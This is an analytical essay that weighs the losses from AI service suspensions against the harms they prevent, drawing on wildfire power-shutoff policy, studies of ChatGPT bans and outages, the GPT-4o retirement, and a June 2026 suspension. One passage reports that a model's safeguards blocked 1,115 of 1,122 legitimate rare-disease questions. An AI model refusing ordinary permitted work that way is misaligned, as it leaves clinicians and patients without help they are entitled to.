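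People who depended on oxygen had fewer ways to prepare. After an earlier shutoff sent some of them to emergency rooms, Xcel and the state's Public Utilities Commission tried to identify households at risk. In December, ten residents of a Boulder housing complex for older people still came close to losing their oxygen. Charlotte Krasnoff, 95, spent three nights without any and took a week or two to recover, according to The Denver Gazette's *Xcel gets an earful from public for power shutoffs in Colorado*. Carolyn Mill, 82, told the commission that she would "probably be dead in less than 24 hours" after another shutoff without notice. She had no internet service and enough battery power for about six hours of oxygen.

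Speakers at the commission's hearing in January 2026 described days without mobile service, internet or landlines, particularly in the mountains. The president of the county firefighters' association said 911 lines had gone down along with the mobile towers. Without phone service, someone whose oxygen is running out may be unable to call an ambulance, and a family may not hear that a fire is coming. No one at the hearing or in the press reports distinguished towers that lost power in the shutoff from those the storm knocked out.

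Water service was disrupted less, at least in town. City of Boulder's *Dec. 17 and 19, 2025, Public Safety Power Shutoffs and Related Outages* reports that the city kept its treatment works, pumps and main traffic signals running on backup power. A household with its own well has no such backup unless it buys a generator, and Edison recorded complaints about well water in California. Where public services lacked enough backup, others had to step in. The Jefferson County jail, for example, took in the entire population of the jail in neighbouring Clear Creek County.

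The commission received 4,000 written comments about the December outages. They show how widely people felt the losses, though people who coped well had little reason to write. Two county commissioners accused Xcel of putting off improvements to its lines and pushing the cost onto residents, but they also said the company had been right to cut the power.

### Who bears the loss

Whether a home loses power can depend on the landscape miles away. More than 30 power lines serve Boulder, and Xcel decides whether to shut off each one based on whether any part of it crosses dangerous ground. One line serving North Boulder continues into dry, windy country along the foothills, so its customers in town lost power while neighbours on another line kept theirs. The same customers are likely to lose power next time because the line will still run through that area.

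The pattern in California was similar. Horing and colleagues estimated that in the 2019 fire season, some kinds of customer in the worst-hit counties lost as much as 10% of the electricity they would normally use from September to December. Mendocino, Lake, Nevada and El Dorado counties, all at high risk of wildfire, lost 2 to 8% across several sectors, while much of the state lost nothing. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) found that two of the three largest utilities used shutoffs more often on lines serving poorer communities.

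Some of the places that bear the cost of shutoffs also benefit from them. Horing and colleagues estimated the benefits using simulations of the fires that damaged lines might have started if the power had stayed on. Lake County, which had some of the heaviest shutoffs, also avoided some of the largest expected losses of buildings. Nevada County fared worse, with the highest estimated cost from shutoffs of any county, about 1% of its residents' economic welfare. Across the state, the expected cost of the shutoffs slightly exceeded the expected benefit, although the shutoffs also removed a small chance of much worse fires. The model is very simplified, and its benefits include only avoided damage to buildings and their contents, not lives saved or smoke avoided.

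The rest of the benefit is spread more widely. Wildfire claims of $30 billion drove PG&E into bankruptcy in 2019, and shutoffs protect a utility's shareholders from similar claims. They also spare customers who never lose power some of the cost of burying lines, which is around $3 million a mile and is shared by everyone who buys electricity from the utility. Warner and colleagues estimated that PG&E could avoid about $30 billion of that spending by combining shutoffs with faster-acting safety switches. All customers would share the saving, although the outages would affect only those on the risky lines.

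Businesses recover little of what they lose in a shutoff. In Colorado, Xcel doesn't reimburse business losses from a safety shutoff. A company representative told Boulder businesses that claims were unlikely to succeed because customers had received notice. The Colorado Sun reported that business owners can't claim on their insurance either, because neither weather nor property damage caused the outage. By that reasoning, the Jamestown café, which lost power because of the storm, might have a better insurance claim than a restaurant whose power Xcel shut off.

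By early March, customers in California had filed 736 claims with Edison over the January 2025 shutoff, about one for every 500 customers who lost power. Spoiled food alone accounted for 678 of the claims, and two were for lost business. Edison assumes a loss of $250 per affected customer, which would put the total at about $91 million. But it uses the $250 figure only to compare the risks of a shutoff with those of a fire, and in its report it reserves the right to dispute the figure if a customer files a claim.

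The Boulder Chamber proposed automatic payments of $200 to each household and $2,500 to each business, with no need to prove a loss. PG&E had recently announced a similar scheme after an outage in California. The $2,500 would cover a tenth of the average loss among businesses in the chamber's survey. They also asked Xcel for a dedicated relief fund, and Xcel's representative offered to raise the idea with colleagues.

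## What people lose when an AI service stops

When an AI service stops, what people lose depends on what they used it for, whereas a power cut leaves everyone on the line without electricity for a number of hours the utility can count. Many people use AI services to do their jobs. Some use them for safety-critical tasks, where a delay could leave people injured or open to attack, and others rely on them for comfort or company. The evidence is best for work, largely because programmers leave a public record of what they do each day.

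### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go four working days in a row without language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The study recruited 11 people online and later dropped one who had not followed the rules. The remaining ten were aged 22 to 36. Six were university students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Four normally used a language model more than 20 times a day.

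Whenever participants wanted to use a model, they opened an online diary instead and described the situation and how they felt. They had to write at least five entries a day and a reflection each evening. Anyone who struggled to abstain could install a browser extension that blocked AI services. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each person for about an hour and sorted the answers into themes. The ten participants wrote 200 diary entries in total, exactly the minimum required, so the total doesn't measure how often they missed the tool.

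Participants had underestimated how much time the models saved them. The English teacher grew nervous about how long it took to find materials, and the DJ decided looking up some equipment was no longer worth the effort. Several found ordinary web searches laborious. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and others accepted lower quality. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't need to be perfect.

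Participants could ask colleagues instead, but they worried about bothering them. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks other people questions that a quick search would answer. Two who did ask colleagues found their help more useful than a model's.

The four days also had benefits. Participants had to work through the reasoning themselves, and they reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own. All ten said relying on models had held back their skills. The software developer, who described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", habitually copied code back and forth without fully understanding it.

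This study was small, its participants were young people who were already heavy users, and it did not measure how much work they completed. It could overstate the loss from suspending one model, because participants gave up every language model at once. One participant normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion, and most customers could do something similar if a single provider went offline.

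In other ways the study probably understates the loss. Participants volunteered, knew the dates and could leave at any time, while a real suspension would also affect people who would have opted out. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, met the same reluctance when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The experiment required developers to do some of their tasks without AI. Many refused to join on those terms, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR (2026) suggested that shorter, more intensive experiments might help, possibly with higher pay. Until someone solves this problem, experiments will tend to miss the people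 who would lose most from a shutdown.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The dispute was about privacy, which has little in common with a dangerous capability, but the ban cut off a working service across a whole country with little warning. Developers in Italy could not opt out, and researchers could compare the country with its neighbours.

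Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared four working days just before the ban with four just after, and checked whether activity changed differently in Italy than in the other three countries. This method removes the effects of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

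The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output. The exception was closing issues, which means marking a reported bug or request as dealt with. On an average day only about 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban reduced that share by roughly a third.

Less experienced developers, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky defined as those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, but the gain then shrank. The statistical evidence for this increase is fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that the quality of their work improved, as measured by the share of their proposed changes that other people's projects accepted.

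Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving beginners code they couldn't tell was faulty. They cite a test from the period, in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. ChatGPT might also have been a distraction.

Their results depend on what they measured. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the two economists measured releases, in which a developer publishes a version of a program for others to use. Among users who belonged to an organisation, the chance of a release fell by 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The version that replaced it doesn't feature this result.

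*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban by comparing developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. The data covered four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. It also reduced developers' uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

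Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most productivity, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding. The length of the studies may explain the difference. Beginners might do well for a few days without a source of wrong answers, then get stuck on problems that ChatGPT would have helped them solve. A longer study also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect Italy and the other countries differently, but it is the better guide to a suspension that lasts for weeks.

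Both studies probably understate the effect on people who relied on ChatGPT, because their averages include developers who had never used it. Italians could also get around the ban with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, or use other AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which still worked. Searches for virtual private networks jumped as soon as the ban began.

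The stock market reacted much more strongly than the programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in firms with low exposure. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions.

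### What outages interrupt

Outages provide more recent evidence, although nobody chooses them and most are short. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) built a registry of failures at AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared it with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade. The records include each new trading program and each trade that existing programs make, so Wu could check separately whether an outage stopped people from building software and whether it stopped the software from running.

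On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer accounts than normal released a new trading program (95% confidence interval 8% to 51%). The number was down by a third again two days later, perhaps because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development, and it appeared to rebound the day after that. Over the four days, the shortfall was about 15%, though the true figure could be close to zero. The same accounts released other kinds of software at nearly their usual rate.

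Programs that were already running kept working during the outages. Trades that exploit price differences stayed at 99% of their normal level. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but the timing of the drop did not match the start and end of the outages, and Wu did not explain the result. A trading program has to act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to reply, so developers use AI to write these programs and then run them without it.

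A suspension stops AI products that need the model each time they are used. A tool that writes up a doctor's notes needs the model for every patient, so it stops as soon as the model does. But if a company used the model to write its payroll software, the software will still pay people during a suspension.

People can also keep working without a model if they have learned from it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace during outages.

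Stock traders seem to have traded less when ChatGPT was down. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, there were eight outages, which lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell by about 10%. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage and was steeper for companies that had published news that day, which suggests that investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

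Chong compares this with an earlier finding that when a power cut affects 0.5% of American customers, share turnover drops by 3 to 7% on the first full day. Because the power cut reached only one customer in 200, while the outage reached everyone who used ChatGPT, the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is more important than electricity. Eight outages is also a small sample, and an investor who trades two hours late, or not at all, doesn't necessarily lose anything.

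None of these measurements comes close to the "90% productivity drop" in Silicon Valley that a start-up founder claimed after a short Claude outage in February 2026 (NDTV, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*). But the older measurements are a poor guide to what people would lose in a stoppage now, because an AI agent can carry out a long task by itself, while a programmer in 2023 typed a question into a chat window and copied out the answer.

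*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, based on data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that code-completion tools increased the number of code changes developers make by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects grew by only 50%. Losing those gains overnight would therefore drastically change developers' daily work but have a smaller effect on the people waiting for their software.

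A suspension can also stop an agent halfway through a task. Somebody then has to work out what the agent has done before finishing the job or starting again. The Italian studies could not have measured this extra work, because hardly anyone used agents in 2023.

### What customers lost in June 2026

Wu's main estimates exclude stoppages of more than 24 hours, so they do not cover the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Evidence of what customers lost in that suspension comes mainly from what they told reporters or wrote themselves, and those accounts describe the disruption but do not quantify it.

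A writer for the technology website ServeTheHome was using Fable 5 for a software project when the suspension stopped the project "in its tracks", according to the site's article *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were still available and worked for other things, but they were much less accurate at this task.

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, whereas households in a power cut have no earlier service to return to. These customers lost the improvements Fable 5 offered over their previous model and any time they had spent setting up Fable 5.

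People who defend computer systems made a more serious complaint. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses in their software and test their defences. Gloster argued that the suspension shortened the limited time defenders have to prepare before attackers make full use of the strongest models. The open letter asking the government to lift its restrictions, which had more than 100 signatories by Bloomberg Government's count, said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

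Users outside the United States had little influence over the decision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. It argues that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can now take it away within days.

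This is the clearest case of safety-critical dependence in the June suspension, but there is little evidence of actual harm. Because Mythos was unavailable for at least two weeks, some companies found flaws later than they otherwise would have. The delay hurts them only if an attacker finds and exploits the same flaw first. None of the customers or experts quoted in these accounts named an attack that Mythos would have prevented.

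Woodward and Rogoyski say the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as missed software updates. They also suggest that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, a company with a long list of known flaws could have spent those two weeks repairing them, though this would have been harder if it relied on Mythos to write the repairs.

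Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction can push people towards "less transparent channels". The rush to virtual private networks in Italy shows how quickly this can happen. In June 2026 Fable 5 was off everywhere, so a virtual private network could not restore access, but a security team could turn to a model with weaker safeguards.

In medicine, a suspension could in principle harm patients as directly as a power cut harms someone on home oxygen. Fable 5 is a poor test of this, partly because it was new and partly because its safeguards blocked many medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a rare-disease test in which they blocked 1,115 of 1,122 questions. The danger to patients depends on whether doctors or nurses can take over the task in time, and whether there are still enough of them with the skills to do it.

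### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI had not expected to upset people, and within days it brought the old model back as an option. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. The protests were even larger the second time.

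OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as a product change, not a preemptive suspension. Safety did play some part, since OpenAI had said that GPT-5 produced less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than GPT-4o. People lost a particular model while ChatGPT kept working, which makes the episode useful for studying attachment to a model separately from the need for a working tool.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained, with high agreement. About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence, about 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6% showed both. One user who ran a creative business called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Another had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's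 not Rui." Users also wrote of grief, of a lost friend and of not having had the chance to say goodbye.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) assigned each of 150 posts from the first two days, mostly from X, to a single category. Naito and an AI model coded them separately and agreed on 82%. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but people who post in Japanese and people who post in English may also differ in other ways, such as what they use ChatGPT for.

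The largest study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers both the first removal of GPT-4o and its final retirement. Wu gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to code them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared working history built up with the model. Checks on this coding are at an early stage. One person has recoded 200 posts, and agreement with the AI models was moderate for most reasons.

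| Study | Posts behind the percentages | Emotional attachment | Practical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482, English | 27% | 13% |
| Naito | 76, English | 38% | 7% |
| Naito | 74, Japanese | 78% | 4% |
| Yiwen Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason | 37% | 11% |

The categories don't match exactly. For practical dependence, the table uses Naito's category for habits and effects on daily life, and Wu's for personalised help and shared history. Emotional attachment is still well ahead in every row.

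The studies show that some people become strongly attached to a model and that thousands cared enough to protest, but they don't show how common such attachment is. The posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. People who needed GPT-4o only for work could switch to GPT-5 and had less reason to join a campaign. Some people may also have exaggerated their feelings for an audience. The studies also didn't follow anyone to see whether the distress lasted.

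Part of the anger was about having no say. Lai found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. The two themes overlap in meaning, since complaining about a loss of choice is close to claiming a right to choose. But posts about a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief, so anger about having no say and grief seem partly separate. A provider might reduce the anger by giving people notice and options, but still leave them grieving.

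A complete shutdown may be harder on users than a replacement. Lai describes a study by Jaime Banks of the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Some users spoke of it as a death. Others tried to recreate their companion on another service. This was easier for people who thought of the companion as an idea or a set of data than for those who felt that it belonged to Soulmate.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

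Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted conversations. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest of the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a user trying to start a romance with the AI. Each had ten messages from the user, and each model went through each scenario five times, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities:

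| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice best left to a professional. Some scenarios showed much larger gaps than the averages. In one about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. When users described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

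Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy, but their test is too limited to prove it. An automated judge, not people, rated the replies. It gave nearly all of them about 9 out of 10 for empathy, so it may have missed differences that a reader would feel. The instructions also told every model to be warm, which would tend to make the models more alike.

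The tests also may not have used the model that people missed. OpenAI kept changing the GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, and Yiwen Wu notes that it never released a permanent copy of the later version to developers. The protests in August 2025 began after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, not GPT-5-mini.

Even a perfect test of empathy would miss the protesters' months of shared history with GPT-4o and their familiarity with its manner, because a scripted conversation starts from nothing. Another model could be just as empathetic without replacing GPT-4o for them.

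The results on crises make it harder to estimate what people lost. Some protesters said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, so they may have been the people most at risk when it missed a warning sign. If the scores are right, removing the model may have caused some users real distress while also making them safer, and their posts would not show the gain in safety.

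## Weighing possible harm against certain loss

To decide whether a suspension is worth what users lose, someone has to estimate the harm it would prevent. The usual method is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. The argument for a preemptive suspension then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the service stays on, there is a probability *p* that it will lead to a harm of size *L*.
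2. Suspending the service would prevent a share *e* of that harm.
3. Suspending the service would cost *C*, which includes everything its users lose and any injuries that result.
4. No cheaper measure would do as well.
5. So whoever controls the service should suspend it if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Here is an invented example. An AI service has 20 million users, who would lose an average of $3 a day without it. Its provider discovers a flaw that will take ten days to fix, so a suspension would cost $600 million. Staff think there is a 1% chance that someone will use the flaw to cause serious harm in those ten days, and that a suspension would prevent 60% of it. The answer then depends on how large the harm would be:

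| | Harm of $5 billion | Harm of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $30 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of suspension | $600 million | $600 million |
| Probability at which suspension breaks even | 20% | 0.5% |

The suspension fails the test in the first case and passes in the second. The break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *L*), is often the most useful of the three numbers, because staff who can't say whether the risk is 1% or 3% may still be confident that it is above 0.5%.

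Passing the test isn't enough, because of the fourth premise. Suppose the provider could switch off only the risky feature, at a cost of $60 million, and prevent 50% of the harm instead of 60%. With $200 billion at stake, this would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, for a net benefit of $940 million. The full suspension would prevent another $200 million of expected harm but cost another $540 million, reducing the net benefit to $600 million.

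### What a day of testing is worth

The 1% in the example may be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose the flaw has a 90% chance of being minor, in which case the probability of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance of being serious, in which case the probability is 9.1%. Suppose also that one day of testing would show which it is. The provider could suspend the service for that day, then restore it if the flaw is minor or keep it off for the other nine days if it is serious.

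If the risk is spread evenly over the ten days and the harm would be $200 billion, the options compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for all ten days | $600 million | $1,200 million | $600 million |
| Suspend for one day, test, and continue only if the flaw is serious | $114 million | $1,103 million | $989 million |
| Test with the service on, and suspend only if the flaw is serious | $54 million | $983 million | $929 million |

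Most of the gain comes from the testing, which usually spares users nine days without the service. Switching the service off during the test adds only $60 million to that gain. It would add more if attackers exploited a flaw as soon as they heard of it, and less if the test took longer or was inconclusive.

With $5 billion at stake, the test has no value because the provider would keep the service running whatever the result. Even if the test found a serious flaw, the probability of harm would be 9.1%, well below the 20% needed to justify a suspension. A short suspension to gather information makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision.

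### The last-resort test

California's shutoff guidelines include a version of the fourth premise. The 2019 guidelines directed utilities to use a shutoff only "as a measure of last resort" and to justify choosing it over the alternatives. CPUC (2021) kept that phrase when it revised the guidelines.

The utilities gave little evidence that they had met the test in 2019. According to DeAngelis, PG&E described the alternatives in detail in only one of its reports from that year, including clearing about 1,200 hazardous trees and disabling the devices that automatically switch a line back on after a fault. Edison asserted that it cut power only after exhausting all other options, but did not explain how it knew. Mussey Grade, one of the groups in the case, called the shutoffs a "go-to" option.

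San Diego Gas & Electric replied that most alternatives involve strengthening its lines, which takes much longer than the time available before a storm. But when a windstorm is two days away, a shutoff may be the only option left because nobody strengthened the line in the previous ten years. Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when it had no quick way to check users' nationality. A useful last-resort test would therefore also cover less disruptive measures that the company could have had ready.

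The test also doesn't compare the possible harm with the losses from a suspension. Suspending the service can be the only remaining way to reduce a risk and still do more damage than it prevents, as in the example with $5 billion at stake.

AI companies have borrowed the phrase "last resort". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, under which it would consider removing a model from the market completely "as a last resort". The reviewers wanted the company to decide beforehand exactly what would trigger removal.

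### The harms that utilities left out

On 3 June 2021 the California commission adopted the ruling DeAngelis had proposed. CPUC (2021) announced that all three large utilities had broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs. Their most basic failure was not weighing the dangers of the shutoffs themselves. According to DeAngelis, they had largely failed even to identify those dangers, including obvious risks to schoolchildren and to people who depend on medical equipment.

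TURN, a party to the case, asked the utilities how they decided that the benefits of a shutoff outweighed the risks. It concluded that PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric had done no cost-benefit analysis and had no working papers to support their decisions. In its reports, PG&E counted the customers who would lose power, including medical baseline customers, but didn't estimate how the shutoff would affect them.

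The utilities insisted that they had considered the public. Edison said it had worked with county emergency offices, and San Diego Gas & Electric said it had balanced the fire risk against customers' "inconvenience and hardship". But they did not dispute that they had failed to document any such weighing in their reports.

The utilities had studied *p* and *L* but had barely studied *C*. A proper comparison might still have supported many of the shutoffs. DeAngelis concluded only that there may have been more shutoffs than necessary, and that weighing the harms might have made them more targeted.

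The utilities had little financial reason to study *C*. PG&E estimated that all its 2019 shutoffs reduced its revenue by $13.8 million, whereas Catherine Wolfram put customers' losses from the October blackouts at about $1 billion. The ruling barred the utilities from raising rates to recover revenue lost in future shutoffs until they improved how they weighed public harm, but it imposed no fine. If that bar had applied in 2019, PG&E would have lost little more than 1% of Wolfram's figure.

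### Choosing which lines to switch off

Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020), in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, turned this comparison into a mathematical problem. Their model gives each line, substation and generator a fire-risk score, based on its location and how likely it is to throw sparks. A computer then decides what to switch off so as to maximise:

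(1 − α) × electricity delivered − α × fire risk

The operator chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the model optimizes only for delivering electricity, and at 1 it switches everything off. The operator can also give extra weight to electricity for hospitals and other essential services.

Rhodes and colleagues tried the model on a standard test grid, laid over an invented map of fire risk in and around Southern California. They compared it with two simpler rules. One switches off every line whose risk score exceeds a threshold, and the other switches off a whole region.

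| Plan | Fire-risk score | Power delivered (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 746 | 8,550 |
| Model, moderate risk | 320 | 8,540 |
| Line threshold, moderate risk | 333 | 8,220 |
| Model, low risk | 58 | 7,210 |
| Line threshold, low risk | 71 | 6,260 |
| Whole region off | 186 | 5,700 |

The model removed more than half the risk while cutting only about 0.1% of the power. It switched off lines the grid could do without and kept risky lines on if they carried a lot of electricity. Shutting off the whole region lost twice as much power as the model's low-risk plan and left three times as much risk. So *C* and *e* depend on both the hazard and how well the operator chooses what to switch off.

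A real grid would probably do less well. The plans leave the grid without spare lines, so one more fault could black out customers. The risk scores also omit fires that spread into neighbouring areas.

Rhodes and colleagues did not say what α should be, because the costs of fires and blackouts are so hard to estimate. Their model can find the least harmful way to reach a given level of risk, but the operator still has to choose the level.

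The same problem appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models ways of slowing AI development. It estimates how much AI service customers would lose under each policy and how much risk of catastrophe would remain. In one comparison, the policy with the smaller loss of service leaves an 8% risk, while the other leaves 2%. The paper doesn't measure risk and lost service in the same units, so its estimates can't show whether the lower risk justifies the greater loss of service.

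### Fires that never started

After a shutoff, inspectors can at least see what the wind did to the lines. The California commission hired Technosylva, a fire-simulation software company, to estimate what the damage found after the 2019 shutoffs would have caused if the power had been on.

The largest shutoff took place from 26 to 29 October. PG&E's crews found 422 places inside the shutoff area where damage would probably have caused an arc. Technosylva's *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis* simulated a 24-hour fire at each place 100 times. The averages for each place added up to 257,570 buildings, 421,271 people and about 3 million acres. PG&E later presented the simulated fires as ones that the shutoff had prevented.

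Technosylva's estimate of the fire damage is much too high. The company assumed that every arc would start a fire and that nobody would try to put it out. It added up the damage from all the fires, even though some would have burned the same ground. It also moved the starting time of some fires to the worst weather within 12 hours.

The first assumption matters most. In the San Diego windstorms described earlier, about one equipment failure in fifty started a fire. At that rate, the 422 cases would have caused about eight fires, and eight average fires would have affected about 5,200 buildings. Both numbers would probably have been higher, because PG&E had already excluded damage that was unlikely to arc.

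Even 5,200 buildings might be enough to justify the shutoff. It affected 967,700 accounts, and at the earlier estimate of $330 per customer per day, three days without power would cost about $960 million. Preventing the fires would offset that cost if the average loss per building were about $185,000. A destroyed house in California could easily cost more than that, but the simulations count every building affected, and firefighters would have saved some of them. Horing and colleagues' separate simulations of the whole season came out slightly against the shutoffs.

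The results also varied greatly from place to place. The worst simulated fire, in Solano County, reached 6,927 buildings, while 115 of the 422 fires affected fewer than 100 people each. Technosylva concluded that shutting off power in some areas may not have been worthwhile.

The other reports give further reasons for caution. Technosylva gives two different totals for buildings in the shutoff of 9 to 12 October, more than 22,400 in the text and 18,819 in a table. Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021) covers five smaller shutoffs, and a cover letter from the commission says that commission staff did not independently validate the findings. The report warns that it estimates only the fires avoided, and that a full assessment must compare them with the harm the outages caused.

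### When nobody knows the probability

Utilities can estimate *p* from long experience. PG&E combines the chance that the weather will cause an outage with the chance that the outage will start a fire. Its models draw on 17 years of weather data and about 650,000 outages, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026).

Even with good records, operators can easily mistake a measure of danger for a probability. In *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shutoff Cost Savings*, Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier shutoff models for relying on a government index of how readily vegetation will burn. The index can be high on a dry, windy winter day when a large fire is very unlikely, so an operator who relies on it may cut off important lines for little benefit. In tests on two model grids,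 Greenough and colleagues reduced expected and worst-case costs by using a measure based on how often large fires had occurred.

A provider that learned of a new jailbreak yesterday has no comparable record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) partly addresses this by breaking a cyberattack into steps and estimating how much a language model helps with each. It also considers how many attackers there are and how often they try. The method can show which step to defend first, and its designers hope it will help set risk thresholds.

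But errors in the steps multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all the errors go the same way, the true probability behind an estimate of 1% could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 32%. In the invented example, both break-even probabilities fall within that range, so the calculation couldn't show whether the true probability is above or below either of them.

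When *p* is this uncertain, the decision depends mostly on *L*, and people can always imagine a larger harm. Doubling *L* halves the probability needed to justify a suspension. Someone who wants the service suspended can therefore win the argument by describing a bigger catastrophe, without any new evidence about the flaw.

### Attackers who can use another model

An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another, whereas shutting off a power line doesn't move the fire risk to a different line. If nine in ten attackers would switch to a model that served them equally well, *e* in the example would fall from 0.6 to 0.06. Even with $200 billion at stake, the suspension would then avoid only $120 million of expected harm and fail the test. Anthropic relied on this argument in June 2026, when it reported that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do.

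The argument works only if the other model is as good for the attacker's real purpose, which matching one demonstration doesn't establish.

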